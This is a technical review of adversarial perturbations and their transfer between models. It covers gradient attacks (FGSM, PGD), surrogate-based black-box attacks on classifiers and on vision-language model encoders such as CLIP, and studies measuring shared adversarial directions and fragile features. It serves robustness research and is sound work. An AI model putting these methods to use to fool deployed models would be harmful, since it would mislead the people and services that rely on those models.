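# Transfer of adversarial examples between models, and attacks without a preset target

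## Perturbations, surrogate models and attack goals

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. In a photograph, it is usually a pattern added to the pixel values that is too faint for a person to notice. A classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) calls this an evasion attack and dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004.

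Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks that classify images. More surprisingly, they found that a perturbation computed on one network could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Because of this effect, called transfer, an attacker who cannot inspect the victim model can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that they can inspect, then use it against the victim.

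Attackers also differ in which output they want from the victim model. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives an output chosen in advance, such as the label "toaster" or a particular caption, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong output. Whether dropping the target gives an attacker a wider range of perturbations to draw on depends on which range is meant, and part of the answer follows from the definitions alone.

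### The budget and the search

An attack adds a perturbation δ to the original input x, so the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget is the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is a measure of size. The most common measure, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value; the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks on image classifiers, follows common practice and uses an L∞ budget of 16/255, which lets each colour value on the usual 0–255 scale change by at most 16. The budget is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines its set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity but leaves richer notions of similarity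 to future research.

To find a harmful δ inside the budget, the attacker needs a quantity to increase. The usual choice is the model's own training loss, J(x, y), which for a classifier is typically the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label y. In training, the gradient of this loss shows how to adjust the model's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

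δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If a unit computes the weighted sum wᵀx, the perturbation adds wᵀδ to it. Choosing δ = ε · sign(w) makes every term of wᵀδ positive, so the sum changes by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of input values. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the sum grows in proportion to n, which is 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one step with ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1)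 gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper "maxout" network an error rate of 89.4%.

A single step trusts the gradient at x to hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it is strictly an ascent because it increases the loss. The search often begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker may restart it many times from different points. The result also depends on which loss the attacker maximizes. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three losses across a collection of classifiers and concluded that none was reliable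 on its own. In its tests, using one or both of the other losses alongside cross-entropy in the same run always made the attack stronger.

### White-box attacks and transfer attacks

These gradient formulas apply only when the attacker can read the model's weights, which makes the attack a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and has two broad options. The attacker can query the victim model and work from its confidence scores or final labels; Vassilev and colleagues note that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can run a white-box attack on a surrogate model and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the victim.

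Researchers define transfer attacks differently. In the limited-knowledge scenario of *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the attacker knows the victim model's classifier type and input features, but not the trained model or its training data. The attacker trains a surrogate on their own data, preferably labelled by the victim. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) allows no access to the victim's architecture, gradients, outputs or labels while the attack is being built. A surrogate trained on the victim's labels should resemble the victim more closely than one trained independently, so a success rate in the first setting is weaker evidence that unrelated models share errors.

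An attack's success on the surrogate is also a poor guide to its success on the victim. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed untargeted perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier, and tested them on the related Inception v4. The one-step attack fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%, while plain iteration fooled the surrogate on 100% and the victim on 22.8%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with newer software and different networks, using ResNet-50 as surrogate and VGG-16 as victim. The one-step attack fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and the victim on 54.6%, while plain iteration fooled the surrogate on 99.6% and the victim on 36.5%.

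Dong and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which each greedy step follows the peculiarities of the surrogate's loss until the search reaches a maximum that other models lack. They added momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths the search path. This raised the attack's success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% and left it at 100% on the surrogate. Overfitting is consistent with these results, but it does not explain what the two models have in common when transfer succeeds.

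### The parts of a vision-language model

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a question or instruction and answer in free text. A typical model has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, which are vectors that represent its content. The adapter, usually a much smaller network, converts those embeddings into vectors that the language model accepts as input. The language model then writes the answer, one word fragment at a time, from the converted vectors and the user's text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the same pipeline more generally as encoding, fusion and output generation, with the adapter as part of fusion.

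The encoder is the natural target because every later part of the model works from its output. A perturbation that shifts the embeddings far enough can change the answer even if the attacker has never accessed the language model. Encoders are also often pretrained separately, and Jain and colleagues point out that a multimodal model inherits any adversarial weaknesses its encoder already had.

The most common surrogate is the vision encoder of CLIP. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and training brings the embedding of a picture close to that of a matching caption. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024) calls CLIP's architecture aligned, as opposed to fused models such as ALBEF, in which another encoder combines the image and text embeddings.

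If the victim contains the encoder on which the attacker computed the perturbation, the attacker has white-box access to part of the victim. Success is then weaker evidence of transfer than success against a model whose encoder was trained independently.

### Attack objectives

Let F be the whole model and J a loss that compares its output with some reference answer. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true answer y:

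maximize J(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen answer t:

minimize J(F(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In code, targeted and untargeted attacks differ only in the label and the sign of the loss. They differ more in practice, where Wang and colleagues allow 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Success rates for the two are not directly comparable, because any wrong answer counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

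For a vision-language model, y and t are sentences, and J adds up the loss over their tokens. A classifier is wrong whenever its label differs from the true one, but a caption can share no words with the reference and still be right, so an untargeted attack on a vision-language model needs a further rule for what counts as an error. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) counts both incorrect answers and answers inconsistent with the visual evidence as errors. Reported success therefore depends partly on who or what judges the answers.

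An attacker can also leave text out of the computation entirely and work on the encoder E alone. Let d be a distance between embeddings, for instance one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The attack then displaces the embedding of the image from where it was:

maximize d(E(x + δ), E(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This objective uses no label, caption or language model. The distance is at its minimum at δ = 0, so the gradient there is zero and the search has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the clean image. A larger problem is that distance in embedding space only approximates the attacker's real aim. The embedding may move far in a direction that has little effect on the language model's output, so the answer stays correct.

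The attacker can instead move the embedding towards that of another picture x′ by minimizing d(E(x + δ), E(x′)). This also uses no text, but it specifies where the embedding should end up. If the attacker wants the victim to describe x′, the attack is effectively targeted, with the target given as a picture instead of text.

As that case shows, "target-free" can mean two things. The attack may have no goal output, as when the attacker only wants the model to be wrong. Or the attacker may train a generator, a network that produces perturbations, without fixing a goal output, and then choose one when using the generator. Such a generator can produce strictly targeted attacks, because only its training is target-free. Evidence about one sense of the term therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

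### Three meanings of "perturbation space"

The claim that target-free attacks open up a larger perturbation space can refer to at least three sets.

The budget region is the set of all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This condition does not depend on the attacker's goal, so the region is the same for targeted and untargeted attacks.

The success set is the part of the budget region where the attack achieves its goal on a given model. For a classifier, let S(t) be the set of perturbations within the budget that produce the label t. The untargeted success set is the union of S(t) over all wrong labels t. It contains every targeted success set by definition, so removing the target may enlarge the success set but cannot shrink it. Since a classifier gives each input one label, the sets S(t) do not overlap, and the size of the untargeted success set is the sum of their sizes over all wrong labels.

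A perturbation transfers when it lies in both the surrogate's success set and the victim's. An untargeted attack can transfer even if the two models make different errors, for example if the surrogate classifies a cat as a fox and the victim classifies it as a rug. A targeted attack transfers only if both models output the chosen label. The shared untargeted set therefore contains all the shared targeted sets, plus the perturbations that cause the two models to make different errors. The size of these shared regions is an empirical question, and researchers have estimated how many independent directions they span.

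The explored set is the set of perturbations that an attack algorithm actually produces. It depends on the loss, the starting point, the step size and the number of runs. It need not grow when the success set grows, because a search that always follows the same gradient will return much the same perturbation even if many others would also have worked.

Restarting the search from random points spreads the results out. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, but the maxima lay about as far apart as two random points in the budget region, and the angles between them were close to 90°. So even an attack with a single fixed loss can have a large explored set if the attacker runs many restarts. The angles are weaker evidence of variety than they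 may seem, because two random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and two perpendicular perturbations can still produce the same wrong label.

### A three-class example

A model with two input values is enough to show the difference between the success set and the explored set. Let the input be a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The classifier gives class A a score of 0, class B a score of x₁ − 1 and class C a score of x₂ − 2, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The original input is the origin, where the scores are 0, −1 and −2, so the classifier predicts A, which is correct. The budget is an L2 limit with ε = 2.2, so the allowed inputs form a disc of radius 2.2 around the origin.

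Class B wins where x₁ exceeds 1, a slice on the right of the disc covering about 22.1% of its area. Class C wins where x₂ exceeds 2, a slice at the top covering 1.6%. The corner where both conditions hold starts at (1, 2), which is √5 ≈ 2.24 from the origin and just outside the disc. The slices therefore do not overlap, and an untargeted attack succeeds on 23.7% of the disc, the sum of the two.

For an L2 budget, the one-step method follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. Dong and colleagues call this variant the fast gradient method. Here, the untargeted loss is the margin, meaning the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. Each targeted loss is the target class's score minus the true class's score. The attacker increases whichever loss applies.

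| Goal | Share of the disc that succeeds | Where one step from the origin ends | Class there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target B | 22.1% | (2.2, 0) | B |
| Target C | 1.6% | (0, 2.2) | C |
| No target | 23.7% | (2.2, 0) | B |

At the origin, B is the strongest wrong class, so the margin rises only along x₁ and the untargeted step goes directly to B. Using cross-entropy instead changes little. Its gradient tilts slightly towards C, and the step ends near (2.06, 0.76), where the label is still B. Smaller steps with projection also end in B when they start from the origin. The untargeted attack has the largest success set of the three but never reaches the C region, while two targeted runs reach both regions.

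Random restarts only partly fix this. With small steps, an untargeted run on the margin ends in C if its starting point satisfies x₂ > x₁ + 1, which is true of about 30% of the disc. Two untargeted runs from random starting points therefore find both regions about 42% of the time, while the two targeted runs find both from almost any starting point.

The difference can determine whether an attack transfers. Suppose a victim scores C exactly as the surrogate does but gives B a score of x₁ − 3, which is negative throughout the disc. The surrogate's untargeted perturbation, (2.2, 0), leaves this victim's output at A, but the perturbation aimed at C fools it.

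*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar one-dimensional example and builds an attack on it. In that example, only one of two wrong classes is reachable within the budget, and the margin loss leads half of all random starts to the wrong end of the interval. Two untargeted restarts find the error 75% of the time, while one run targeting each wrong class always finds it. The paper's attack, MultiTargeted, generalizes this approach by aiming at a new class on each restart. Each run is a targeted search, but the goal is still untargeted because any wrong label counts as success, so whether theogal has a target is a separate choice from whether the search has one.

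MultiTargeted provably finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier and a convex budget region if the number of restarts is at least the number of classes minus one. Untargeted search has no such guarantee. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, untargeted search with two restarts found an existing error 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was reachable. The gap between the two methods is modest, but it widens when fewer wrong classes are reachable, as with a robust model.

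Deep networks are not linear, so the theorem may not hold for them. Gowal and colleagues compared the two searches, using equal amounts of computation, on networks trained on perturbed inputs to make them more robust (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD reduced one well-known model's accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. On a second model, the accuracies were 53.70% and 53.07%. Adding untargeted restarts barely helped, which suggests that random starting points almost never led to the regions containing some of the errors. On three ImageNet models, targeted search did better once it aimed at the two strongest wrong classes.

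On MNIST the order was reversed, with accuracy falling to 88.21% under untargeted PGD and 88.43% under MultiTargeted, which was therefore the slightly weaker attack. The proposed explanation is that this network is far from linear around its inputs, so a search aimed at any one class easily gets stuck, and computing time is better spent on more starting points than on more targets. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly. All of these results are white-box, and the differences are a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy. They show that the choice of targets during the search changes which errors an attacker finds, and that the direction of the effect depends on the shape of the model's loss around the input.

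## Counting the perturbation directions that two models share

How often perturbations transfer between two models depends on how much the models' success sets overlap. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported the first direct measurement of that overlap. The work is now dated, since its models are small, its main dataset is MNIST, and all its attacks are untargeted. It is still the place to start because it counted the shared directions, whereas later studies of larger networks mostly measured something else.

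An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the success set is a region in 784-dimensional space, and its volume is impractical to measure. Tramèr and colleagues instead counted how many mutually perpendicular, or orthogonal, perturbations succeed on the same image. If dozens succeed, the region is broad in many independent directions. Two such regions are more likely to intersect than two narrow spikes with only one successful direction each, which would rarely coincide.

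### From one gradient to many directions

The method, called the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), treats the surrogate's loss as linear around the input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a perturbation r,

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + gᵀr

Suppose the surrogate makes a mistake once its loss has risen by γ. With an L2 budget of ε, the best single perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖. If that is more than γ, the attacker has some slack and can turn away from g while still raising the loss enough. The fraction of the maximum increase that the attacker needs is

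α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

(The paper's main text prints this fraction upside down, but the method requires it this way round.) The task is then to find as many orthogonal unit vectors as possible whose inner product with g is at least α‖g‖. A lemma gives the exact maximum in d dimensions:

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

If α = 0.2, a direction only has to achieve a fifth of the maximum increase in loss, and the lemma allows 25 orthogonal directions. A 26th is impossible by Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared components of the gradient g along orthogonal directions add up to at most ‖g‖², and the squares of 26 components of at least 0.2‖g‖ would add up to at least 1.04‖g‖². To construct the 25, we can rotate the axes until g has a component of exactly ‖g‖/5 along 25 of them and none along the rest, then use those 25 axes as the directions. Each raises the loss by the required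 amount but lies about 78° from the gradient, so none looks much like the perturbation that a one-step attack would return.

The number of directions depends on the perturbation budget ε as well as the model. Doubling ε halves α and so quadruples the number, up to a maximum of d.

In practice γ is unknown. Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each input and kept the one for which the most perturbations made the surrogate misclassify it. They then tested those perturbations on the victim. The count therefore depends on the networks' actual outputs, and the linear approximation is used only to generate candidates.

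### Counts on digits and malware

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to two pairs of MNIST classifiers. In the fully connected pair, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and the surrogate has fewer layers than the victim. In the convolutional pair, the early layers respond to small patches of the image. They limited each perturbation to an L2 length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

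| Average per image | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Those that also fool the victim | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points of the spanned space that fool the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random points of the spanned space that fool the victim | 89% | 63% |

The paper's headline figure, a shared space of about 25 dimensions, comes from the fully connected pair, where 56% of the surrogate's directions also work on the victim. For the convolutional pair, whose design is closer to later image classifiers, the share is 15%, or about two directions per image. An ordinary gradient step transferred 68% of the time between the convolutional networks, compared with about 95% between the fully connected ones. These transfer rates exclude images that either model already got wrong and perturbations that failed on the surrogate.

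Random points in the spanned space fool the convolutional victim 63% of the time, although few of the directions that span the space do. The geometry of the method suggests an explanation. In the example with α = 0.2, each direction captures a fifth of the gradient, but an equal mixture of two captures 0.28 of it, and an equal mixture of all 25 is the gradient direction itself. If the random points are mostly mixtures with positive weights, they raise the source model's loss by more than the separate directions do, so they can lose more of their effect in transfer and still fool the victim.

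The signs of the weights matter because, in the linear approximation, reversing a perturbation lowers the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up with the same lead author, notes that the set of adversarial perturbations is not strictly a subspace, since a subspace contains the zero perturbation, which is harmless. It describes the set as a cone, whose dimension varies with ε.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar count on DREBIN, a dataset of malicious and benign Android apps, using 1,000 binary features to describe each app. They divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. Because the groups shared no features, the perturbations were orthogonal. On average, 42 groups changed the surrogate's classification, and 22 of those also changed the victim's. They did not test whether the altered apps would still behave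 as before.

Another method, which searched only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, gave much worse transfer. It found 2.58 orthogonal directions on average in the fully connected surrogate. A single perturbation found this way transferred only 17% of the time, and for 70% of the images, none of the perturbations that fooled the surrogate transferred. This kind of search can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step does, and a perturbation that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary will fail on the victim if the victim's boundary is slightly further out.

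### The distance between decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the surface on which a classifier's label changes. To compare the boundaries of two models, Tramèr and colleagues moved from each test input along a straight line, in steps of 0.05, and recorded the distance at which each model's label changed. The difference between the two distances is the inter-boundary distance. They measured it along lines toward an adversarial example, toward the nearest test input of another class, and toward a random input that the model labelled differently. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network.

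The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction, farther away in directions between classes, and farthest in random directions. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the surrogate's boundary. In the direction of the nearest input of another class, for example, the logistic regression changed its label after a distance of about 4, and the average gap to the other models' boundaries was below 1. So the models' boundaries are similar even in directions that no attacker chose. But when the surrogate was a support vector machine, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because their implementation trained a separate classifier for each digit against all the others.

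For a pair of fully connected networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. The victim's boundary was therefore at most 1.96 away on average, so a perturbation of length 5 goes far past both. A perturbation of length 1.7 would cross the average surrogate boundary but could easily stop short of the victim's. Overshooting the surrogate's boundary makes transfer likely, and the low transfer rate of the search that stays within the linear region is consistent with this.

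With an adversarially trained victim, the gap rose to 0.63. This brought the sum to 2.27, still less than half the budget, so perturbations from the undefended surrogate continued to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundary but had made the gradient near the input an unreliable indicator of where the boundary was, an effect called gradient masking. This misdirects white-box attacks that follow the gradient, but not perturbations computed on another model, which don't use it.

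*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found the same effect on ImageNet. An adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% under a one-step white-box attack and 40.8% under the strongest of a set of transferred attacks. As a remedy, the paper proposed training partly on perturbations computed on other, fixed models. For a second network, Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the error under the strongest transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on clean images.

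Later measurements are evidence against the claim that adversarial training leaves the decision boundary in place. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) perturbed CIFAR-10 images by an L2 length of 0.25 in the direction in which they found the boundary closest. This cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, but an adversarially trained network's only from 90.83% to 79.93%. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, cites evidence that perturbations from non-robust surrogates do not transfer to adversarially trained models. The 2017 result seems to describe an early form of adversarial training, tested on an easy dataset with a large perturbation budget, and it is a poor guide to well-defended models today.

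### A sufficient condition and a counter-example

Tramèr and colleagues found a condition on the data under which, if two simple models are accurate but easy to fool, a perturbation that fools one must also fool the other. They also found a dataset for which this does not hold.

The condition concerns an attack that needs no surrogate. In a task with two classes, let δ be half the difference between the classes' average inputs. The attack shifts every input a distance ε along δ, towards the other class. Consider any classifier of the form wᵀφ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into features and w weights them. A neural network has this form if φ is everything before the last layer. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the classes' average features, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and δ_φ.

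Shifting the input moves the features partly along δ_φ and partly sideways. Let a be the average movement along δ_φ towards the other class and c the average sideways movement, both measured in units of the length of δ_φ. The theorem states that the shift fools the classifier on some inputs if Δ is well above the classifier's error rate and

a ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · c

So the features must move at least half the distance between the class averages, plus an allowance in case the sideways movement favours the correct class. The printed allowance is too small because the proof assumes that the cosine between w and a direction perpendicular to δ_φ is at most 1 − Δ, when it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.51, the value measured for the quadratic model below, using the correct bound raises the coefficient of c from 0.96 to 1.69.

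The experiment itself does not depend on that factor. It used the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, with ε = 4:

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Meets the condition as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

One perturbation rule, computed from the data alone, fools all four kinds of model to some extent. The linear and quadratic models whose weights did not align with the class difference had low accuracy on this task, so a model of either kind could hardly classify well without being vulnerable. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) later proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that linear classifiers that separate the same data always share some adversarial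 directions, and that those trained on independent samples from the same distribution share them with high probability.

Charles and colleagues extended the result to large classes of two-layer networks and found that adversarial directions for these networks transfer to linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. They take this asymmetry as a sign that perturbations from more complex models transfer better. *RobustBlack* lists empirical findings that suggest the opposite, that simpler, shallower surrogates tend to do better against complex victims. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, so it does not settle the question for deep ones.

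The counter-example uses the same 3s and 7s. On the original digits, perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels at the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative by itself, so the linear model doesn't use them and still relies on the shape of the digit. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the class perfectly.

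Both models were still easy to fool, the linear model with an ordinary gradient perturbation and the quadratic model with a change to the signs of the central pixels. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, and fooling both required adding the two together. Adversarial examples therefore may not transfer between two models even when both are accurate and easy to fool, because the models can use different features to solve the same task. The dataset is contrived, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

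More recent experiments show that transfer weakens gradually as models become less alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied how similarly pairs of models arranged their internal features. The average transfer rate was 98% for the most similar arrangements, 33% for an intermediate case and 5% for the least similar. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers to be dissimilar and reported a 67% gain in robustness against transferred PGD attacks with ε = 0.05.

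Similarity here has to mean that the models respond to the input in similar ways. The superposition study proves that if one model's features are a rotated copy of another's, the best attack directions in the input are identical, even though the internal coordinates differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a consistent result for CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 95% accuracy. Perturbations added to the pixels could transfer, but perturbations added directly to a network's internal representations generally did not, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. Those attacks were targeted, so the test was stricter than the one Tramèr and colleagues used.

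### What holds for larger networks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the counting method to L∞ budgets and applied it to 500 ImageNet photographs, searching for up to 100 directions in each. For an ordinary Inception v3, it found more than 50 orthogonal directions for 30% of the photographs. For the adversarially trained version at the larger budgets, it found no directions for about 80% of the photographs and 90 or more for most of the others. Because the method starts from the gradient, a count of zero may only mean that gradient masking has hidden the directions.

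Paiton and colleagues avoided this dependence on one gradient. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. At an L2 length of 0.25, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.91% along the first direction and 10.48% along the tenth; at 0.5, it was zero along all ten. They found similar distances in two architectures and concluded that the training method matters far more than the architecture. They also tried random mixtures of the directions, with positive and negative weights, and found that the boundary was close along those too. However, they could report only mixtures that kept the pixel values valid. These results contradict the early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples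 are isolated points, and confirm on newer networks that the success set is broad.

Experiments also support the assumption of a nearly linear loss fairly well. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) restricted PGD to a random selection of the input values of an ImageNet ResNet-50. If the loss is linear and the attacker controls a fraction s of the values, success should depend only on ε√s for an L2 budget ε and on ε·s for an L∞ budget ε. When plotted against these quantities, the measured success curves for different values of s nearly coincided. At a fixed budget, success dropped sharply only when s fell below about 10%.

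*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that perturbations are confined to few dimensions, because each gradient step lies in a space with no more dimensions than the classifier has classes. This is compatible with the 44 directions that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, which has ten classes, because the two results describe different sets. Any gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, so at a given MNIST input there are at most ten independent gradients to follow. Each of the 44 directions is only partly aligned with a gradient and can have components in the other dimensions. An attack that follows gradients can therefore have a small explored set inside a success set that extends in many more directions.

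Liu and colleagues also provide indirect evidence that different architectures share perturbation directions. They used a reference model with a different architecture and different training data to construct a small search space, then confined query-based attacks on the victim to it. The attacks consistently needed fewer queries, which suggests that the useful directions partly carry over. But this measures query savings, not the number of shared directions. None of these studies counts the orthogonal directions that two ImageNet-scale networks share, so they provide no large-model equivalent of the 24.87 and 2.24 reported for MNIST.

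An older explanation of why the overlap exists has not held up on large models. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that perturbations transfer because they align with a model's weights, and that different models learn similar weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts that this alignment fails for ImageNet models. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, also notes that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights, and suggests that the similarity may be limited to small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with quite different weights can still compute similar functions and have nearby decision boundaries, for instance if they rely on the same features of the data.

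## Do shared fragile features explain transfer?

One perturbation can fool two networks with quite different weights if both rely on the same patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, whether or not a person can see it, so separately trained models pick up many of the same fragile ones. Later experiments support this account for the perturbations that standard attacks produce. They also show that other adversarial perturbations exist, and that two models can share features without making the same mistake.

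### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robust if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst change to each input that the budget allows:

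E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust, or fragile, feature meets the first condition but not the second.

The paper analyses a task with two Gaussian classes, and a small example of that kind illustrates its account. Suppose an input has two values, x₁ and x₂. x₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. x₂ averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of either value alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The best classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 40, and is right 99.8% of the time.

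An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 hardly weakens x₁ but pushes the average of x₂ to the wrong side of zero. This cuts the classifier's accuracy to 39%, while a classifier that used x₁ alone would still be right 94.5% of the time. Any linear classifier fitted to enough of this data ends up with weights in roughly the ratio 4 to 40, so the same shift works on all of them.

### Training on relabelled images

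Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain useful features by training new models on them. For each training image, they chose a target label t, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output t, and relabelled the image as t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with photographs of dogs marked as cats. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with their correct labels. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one would learn nothing that helped on clean images.

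They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned the same wrong class to every image of a given class.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed-rule target as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so in both versions the new classifier learned a good deal from the perturbations.

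In the random version, a perturbation towards "cat" may also add a faint trace of the visible features of cats. A new model could learn from that trace, since the random labels are otherwise unrelated to the image. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88% to this effect. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the fixed-rule version controls for it. In that version, every dog image still looks like a dog but has the same wrong label, so a model that learned the visible features would do worse than chance on clean images. The fixed-rule accuracy of 43.7%, though lower, is therefore the stronger evidence.

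The two-value example behaves the same way. If we perturb each input towards the other class and swap its label, the best classifier for the new data has weights of −3.2 on x₁ and 40 on x₂. It has learned x₁ backwards and x₂ correctly, and it still gets 62% of clean inputs right, which is better than chance.

A companion experiment removed the fragile features instead. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained model and, for each training image, adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the model's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image. A classifier trained normally on these adjusted images had good accuracy even under attack. When they used a standard model to build the images, the classifier did well on clean images but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability thus depends partly on the data, not only on the architecture or the training method.

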